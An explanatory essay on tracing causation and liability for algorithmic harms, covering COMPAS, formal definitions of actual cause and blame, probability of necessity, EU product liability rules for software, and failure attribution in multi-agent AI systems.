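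ProPublica also found, without relying on the regression, that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which owns the program, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups: of those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct. Popoola and Sheppard note that a score generally cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates.

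Northpointe could have avoided the dispute over how COMPAS used age by rerunning the program on the same files with only the age changed. But among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS would still have rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Whether a court should accept those error rates depends on whether it may rely on criminal records that partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

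## How is responsibility for a harm traced to a cause?

When a court decides who is liable for a harm, it usually starts by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular factor. If not, the factor is a but-for cause. The US Supreme Court used this test for sex discrimination in *Bostock*. If a bank typed an applicant's savings as −1 instead of +1, and would have lent to her with the right figure, the typing error is a but-for cause of the refusal.

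The but-for test fails when two factors were each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a third lender refuses anyone with savings below 0 and also anyone with an employment length below 0. The refused applicant has −1 for both. If we change either entry alone, the other rule still excludes her, so by the but-for test neither entry caused the refusal. A lender whose employment rule was unlawful could use this result to argue that it would have refused her anyway.

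### Actual causes

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause", the cause of one particular event, to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares it with an update from 2005 and a third version. All three have the same outline. A fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

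1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. In some permitted scenario, changing the fact would have changed the outcome.
3. The fact contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

The versions differ in which scenarios they permit. In the original version, we may change other facts. If we give the applicant a long employment history on paper, her savings decide the case, because the lender refuses her with savings of −1 and accepts her with +1. Low savings are therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is short employment. (An extra condition guards against false causes. In the changed scenario, low savings must still lead to a refusal, even if we return any of the steps in between to what actually happened.)

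The 2015 version is stricter because we may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Her employment length therefore stays at −1, and changing her savings alone makes no difference. Changing both entries does make a difference, and both changes are needed, so the actual cause is the pair and each entry is only "part of a cause".

Now suppose the lender's software checks savings first and stops as soon as a check fails. It refused this applicant before checking her employment length. The but-for test still finds no cause, because she would have failed the employment check even with higher savings. In the 2015 version, however, we may hold fixed the fact that the employment check did not reject her, which is true because it never ran. Higher savings would then have got her the loan, so low savings are the actual cause.

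| | Both rules applied | Savings checked first |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither entry | Neither entry |
| Halpern and Pearl's original version | Each entry | Savings |
| Halpern's 2015 version | The pair, with each entry part of a cause | Savings |

The answer in the last column depends on which of the two checks the code runs first. It seems right as an account of what happened, since the employment rule was never applied to this applicant. But it is a poor guide to her next application, because higher savings would only get her to the employment check. If the employment rule is unlawful, the people it harmed are those who passed the savings check and were then rejected under the employment rule, and an auditor should look for them.

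Halpern proves that a but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions, so the versions differ only in harder cases. He does not claim that any version is the correct one. He sees no convincing way to argue for that and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

If ten facts were all actual causes, a court may still want to know how much each mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility as

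$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other facts we must change before the outcome depends on this factor. Anything that is not an actual cause gets zero. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one vote can decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, and each has a degree of 1. When the third lender applies both of its rules, each of the applicant's two entries has a degree of 1/2.

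These degrees can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 vote they total 6, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit for the victory into six equal parts. Both ideas have a place in law. A court can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, and they can then argue among themselves about how to divide it.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for a result, the system has backups. This sensitivity to backups is a weakness for accountability, because a lender could reduce an unlawful rule's degree of responsibility to 1/10 by adding nine lawful rules that exclude the same person. The rule would still be unlawful, although it would matter less to the result in that person's case.

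Blame also depends on what someone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame for an action as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has a live bullet and the others have blanks, and none knows who has the bullet. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance of having it, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

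In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about this danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could answer that the medical literature describes the side effect, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor should have known, the degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern leave it to courts to decide which state of knowledge counts. For automated decisions, the lawyer's standard seems better, because otherwise a company could avoid blame by never testing its software.

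They also deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives that were available, which a moral judgement would have to include.

### Would it have happened anyway?

We could settle the lender's case because we know its rules, but nobody has such rules for a human body. Suppose a hospital uses a program to set doses of a blood-thinning drug. In a trial, the hospital randomly assigns patients to have their doses set by the program or by staff. Severe bleeding occurs in 6% of the program's patients and 2% of the staff's. One of the program's patients bleeds severely and sues. Would she have bled if staff had set her dose?

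The probability of necessity is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that both in fact occurred:

$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y_{X=0} = 0 \mid X = 1,\ Y = 1\bigr)$$

Here X = 1 means the program set the dose, Y = 1 means the patient bled, and the subscript means staff set the dose instead. According to Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), lawsuits often depend on this idea.

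The trial is enough to give a lower limit. Of every 100 patients in the program's group, 6 bled. Because the assignment was random, about 2 of the same 100 would have bled under staff dosing. Even if both of them are among the 6, the other 4 bled only because the program set the dose. The probability is therefore at least 4 in 6:

$$\text{PN} \ge 1 - \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X=0)}{P(Y=1 \mid X=1)} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.06} \approx 67\%$$

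The probability that the program caused a bleed could be as high as 100%, if the program protected the 2 patients who would have bled under staff dosing and harmed 6 others. If we assume that the program never prevents a bleed, the probability is exactly 67%. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, likewise gets an exact value by assuming "no prevention".

In many countries, a claimant in a civil case must show that her account is more likely than not, with a probability above 50%. On these figures the patient succeeds. The lower limit exceeds 50% whenever the factor more than doubles the rate of harm. A smaller increase does not show that the factor probably made no difference, so a doubled rate should not be treated as the legal threshold. If the rates were 3% and 2%, the lower limit would be 33%, but the true probability could be anything up to 100%. One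 article cited in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) calls the link between relative risk and the probability of causation "a methodologic error that has become a social problem".

The calculation also relied on random assignment. If doctors had used the program mainly for their sickest patients, those patients might have bled more often no matter who chose the dose. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) notes that with only observational data of this kind, the limits are 0 and 1. The figures of 6% and 2% would then prove nothing about the patient without further assumptions.

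Even a perfect trial may not settle one person's case. Suppose half of all patients have weak kidneys, and the program ignores this.

| | Bled under the program | Bled under staff | Lower limit for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak kidneys | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Healthy kidneys | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| All patients | 6% | 2% | 67% |

If the claimant has healthy kidneys, she would win her case on the overall figure of 67%, although the program made no difference to the bleeding rate among patients like her. Kuroki shows that measuring such characteristics narrows the limits, but adding another, such as her age, could move them again. It is not obvious how many must be included before the statistics describe her. The rates also miss changes in timing. If the program made a patient bleed a year earlier than she otherwise would have, it could harm her without changing the final count.

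A fixed threshold can also make total compensation too high or too low. If 6% of patients are injured with the program and 2% without it, and the program prevents no injuries, all six injured patients in every hundred would receive full compensation, although the program harmed only four. With rates of 3% and 2%, none of the three would receive anything, although the program harmed one.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

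A patient injured by a program will soon be able to use stricter European rules against its manufacturer. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was a day later, which would have left products launched on 9 December covered by neither directive, since the old one covers only products from before that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Council of the European Union, 2025) corrected the date. Member states apply the directive through national laws, some of which are late. Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

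Software now counts as a product, even if customers use it over the internet, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable whether or not it was careless. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

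The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Under its preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024), purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore does not help the applicant who was refused a loan, though it might cover the patient's bleeding.

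Her main difficulty is that the manufacturer has the evidence. Once she has made a plausible case in court, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can order it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them. The manufacturer can also ask her for evidence, such as medical records, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

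Several presumptions then help her.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
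| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

If a patient proves that the program sets doses too high for people with weak kidneys, and she has weak kidneys, the court should presume that the overdose caused her bleeding, since bleeding is typical of too much blood thinner. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption by showing that she would have bled even at the right dose. It can rebut any of the other presumptions too.

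The last row in the table matters most for opaque systems. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and states that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to prove. The EU's legislators describe this as easing the burden of proof without reversing it, because the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Once the claimant has shown this, any remaining uncertainty counts against the manufacturer.

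The directive does not define "likely". According to its preamble, national law often requires a high degree of probability. Where it does, a 67% chance that the program caused the bleeding might be too low for the ordinary standard of proof but enough for the presumption. The presumption may change less where courts already require only that causation be more likely than not.

The directive also protects the patient's compensation when others share responsibility for the harm. If a nurse should have noticed the wrong dose, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, although the patient's own carelessness can reduce it. If the error came from a component the manufacturer built in, the patient can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the manufacturer of the whole program. The two companies can then use national law to recover money from each other, and a degree of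 responsibility might be useful evidence when they do.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any damage that national law covers, including invasions of privacy. According to EUbusiness, it contained a "presumption of causality" for victims who could show that someone had broken a relevant duty and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. Depending on national law, the directive could have helped people with purely economic losses, which the product rules don't cover.

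According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal, and officially withdrew it in October 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that, in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, the Commission blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said the AI Act and the product rules provide partial cover. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already argued in an interview that fines under that law punish companies without compensating victims, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want the directive back, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act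 sufficient.

### Do courts need to know how the system works?

The presumptions let a court award compensation without anyone explaining why the software failed. In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski (2024) takes a different view of what liability requires, arguing from early AI cases around the world that explainable AI is necessary for causal explanations of the harm AI systems do. The paper's subtitle describes the EU's approach as a "refuge of ignorance".

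There is a good case for this position. A presumption determines who pays when nobody knows what happened, but it does not make future patients safer. An honest manufacturer that cannot explain its own product gains little from the right to rebut the presumption. If companies pay for harms they did not cause, and careless companies cannot be told apart from careful ones, liability gives them all less reason to find and fix defects.

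Courts, however, have long decided cases without full explanations. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a customer cut by the glass does not have to describe the bottle's flaw. In *Essop*, the UK Supreme Court let claimants challenge a test even though nobody could say why minority candidates failed it more often. Explanations of a model can also mislead a court. Two experts could give the same input different scores by choosing different value functions, and neither score would establish whether the patient would have bled without the defect.

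Rerunning the software is better evidence of its part in the harm than an explanation is. If the program set a dose of 10 mg for the patient, but sets 5 mg after its maker corrects the kidney calculation, the error was a but-for cause of the higher dose. An expert needs access to the program and the patient's records to run this test, but nobody needs to understand every step of the program. Whether 5 mg would have prevented the bleeding is a medical question that can't be resolved by explaining the software.

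Rerunning works less well when the defect has no clear location. Unlike a formula with a wrong number in it, a neural network trained on too few kidney patients has no obvious corrected version, because retraining it on better data could produce many different networks. If 70 of 100 such networks set a safe dose for this patient, an expert could tell the court that the poor training data probably made the difference to her dose. This is again a probability, and it depends on how the expert chose the better data. An explanation could help here by showing that the original network ignored kidney function, which would at least identify the defect.

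### Which agent made the mistake?

Some systems now consist of several AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task by passing work to one another. Suppose the hospital's system has three. The first reads the patient's weight from her records, the second calculates the dose, and the third checks it. The first enters 80 kg, but the patient weighs 50 kg. The second calculates the correct dose for 80 kg, and the third approves it because the dose matches the weight that agent was given.

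Finding the step responsible is a problem called failure attribution. *DCFA* (2026) describes the target as the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. This is a but-for test, and in principle an investigator can carry it out:

1. Keep the record of everything the agents did before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step with a correct one, here a weight of 50 kg.
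3. Run the system again from that point and see whether it now succeeds.
4. Repeat this for other suspected steps, and select the earliest whose correction works.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system that succeeds on a single rerun might have succeeded even without the correction. An investigator should therefore run it many times with the wrong weight and many times with the right one. If it fails in 80% of runs with the wrong weight and 20% with the right one, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 20/80 = 75%, by the same formula as before. The comparison is not confounded, because the investigator chose which weight to enter.

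The procedure has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the second agent also used a formula that doubles every dose, correcting only the weight or only the formula might not prevent the harm, and the investigator would have to replace both steps. Some steps, such as emailing a real patient, also cannot be repeated.

Which agent is at fault also depends on the definition used. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for failure attribution, uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation would fail. In the example, failure became inevitable only when the third agent approved the dose, because until then it could still have opened the patient's records and noticed the wrong weight. By this definition the fault lies with the third agent, while the other definition places it with the agent that misread the weight. Both answers are useful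 to an engineer, but a company that supplied only one of the agents would care a great deal which definition a court used.

Rerunning a long task takes a lot of compute, so most research uses a language model to read the record and find the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which a method identifies the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent may take many steps, so a method can choose the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

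On Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and only 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Later that year, West and colleagues prompted a model to infer why each step went wrong, propose a correction and predict what would have followed, much like the three-step calculation used for recourse. They reported a step accuracy of 47% on records from automatically generated systems and 29% on records from systems that people had designed. The corrected steps were not actually rerun, so these attributions rest on the model's predictions of what a but-for test would show.

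Later results are harder to compare. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added a filter that first selects the unusual parts of a record, which improved the agent accuracy of six existing methods by 11.2% and their step accuracy by 7.7%. Long records remain a problem, and *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (August 2026) still describes the accuracy of even the most powerful models as limited. A court should not treat such a method's answer as proof, but engineers can use it to choose which steps to rerun first, as they would with a fault in a large website.

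The injured patient may not need to know which agent made the mistake, because under the product rules the manufacturer of the whole system is liable for the components it built in. The companies behind the agents need to know so they can divide the cost of compensation, and whoever has to repair the system needs to know too.

### Causes without fault, and liability without a cause

Someone can cause a harm without being at fault for it. The hospital's decision to admit the patient was a but-for cause of her bleeding, since she would not have received the drug at home, but nobody would blame the hospital for admitting her. Likewise, a doctor may cause a death without being at fault by prescribing a drug with a side effect that nobody could have known about. Someone can also be at fault without causing the harm. If the manufacturer never tested its program on people with weak kidneys, it was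 careless and a regulator might fine it, but that carelessness did not cause the bleeding of a patient with healthy kidneys who received the right dose.

Under the product rules, a manufacturer is liable even without fault, unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. National law can remove this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the manufacturer's own ignorance does not excuse it.

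Liability can fall on someone who did not cause the harm. If the program's manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim compensation from its authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that has agreed in writing to carry out certain tasks for the manufacturer. The representative may never have seen the program, and the dose would have been the same with a different representative. The representative is liable so that the patient has someone in the EU to sue, and it can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.
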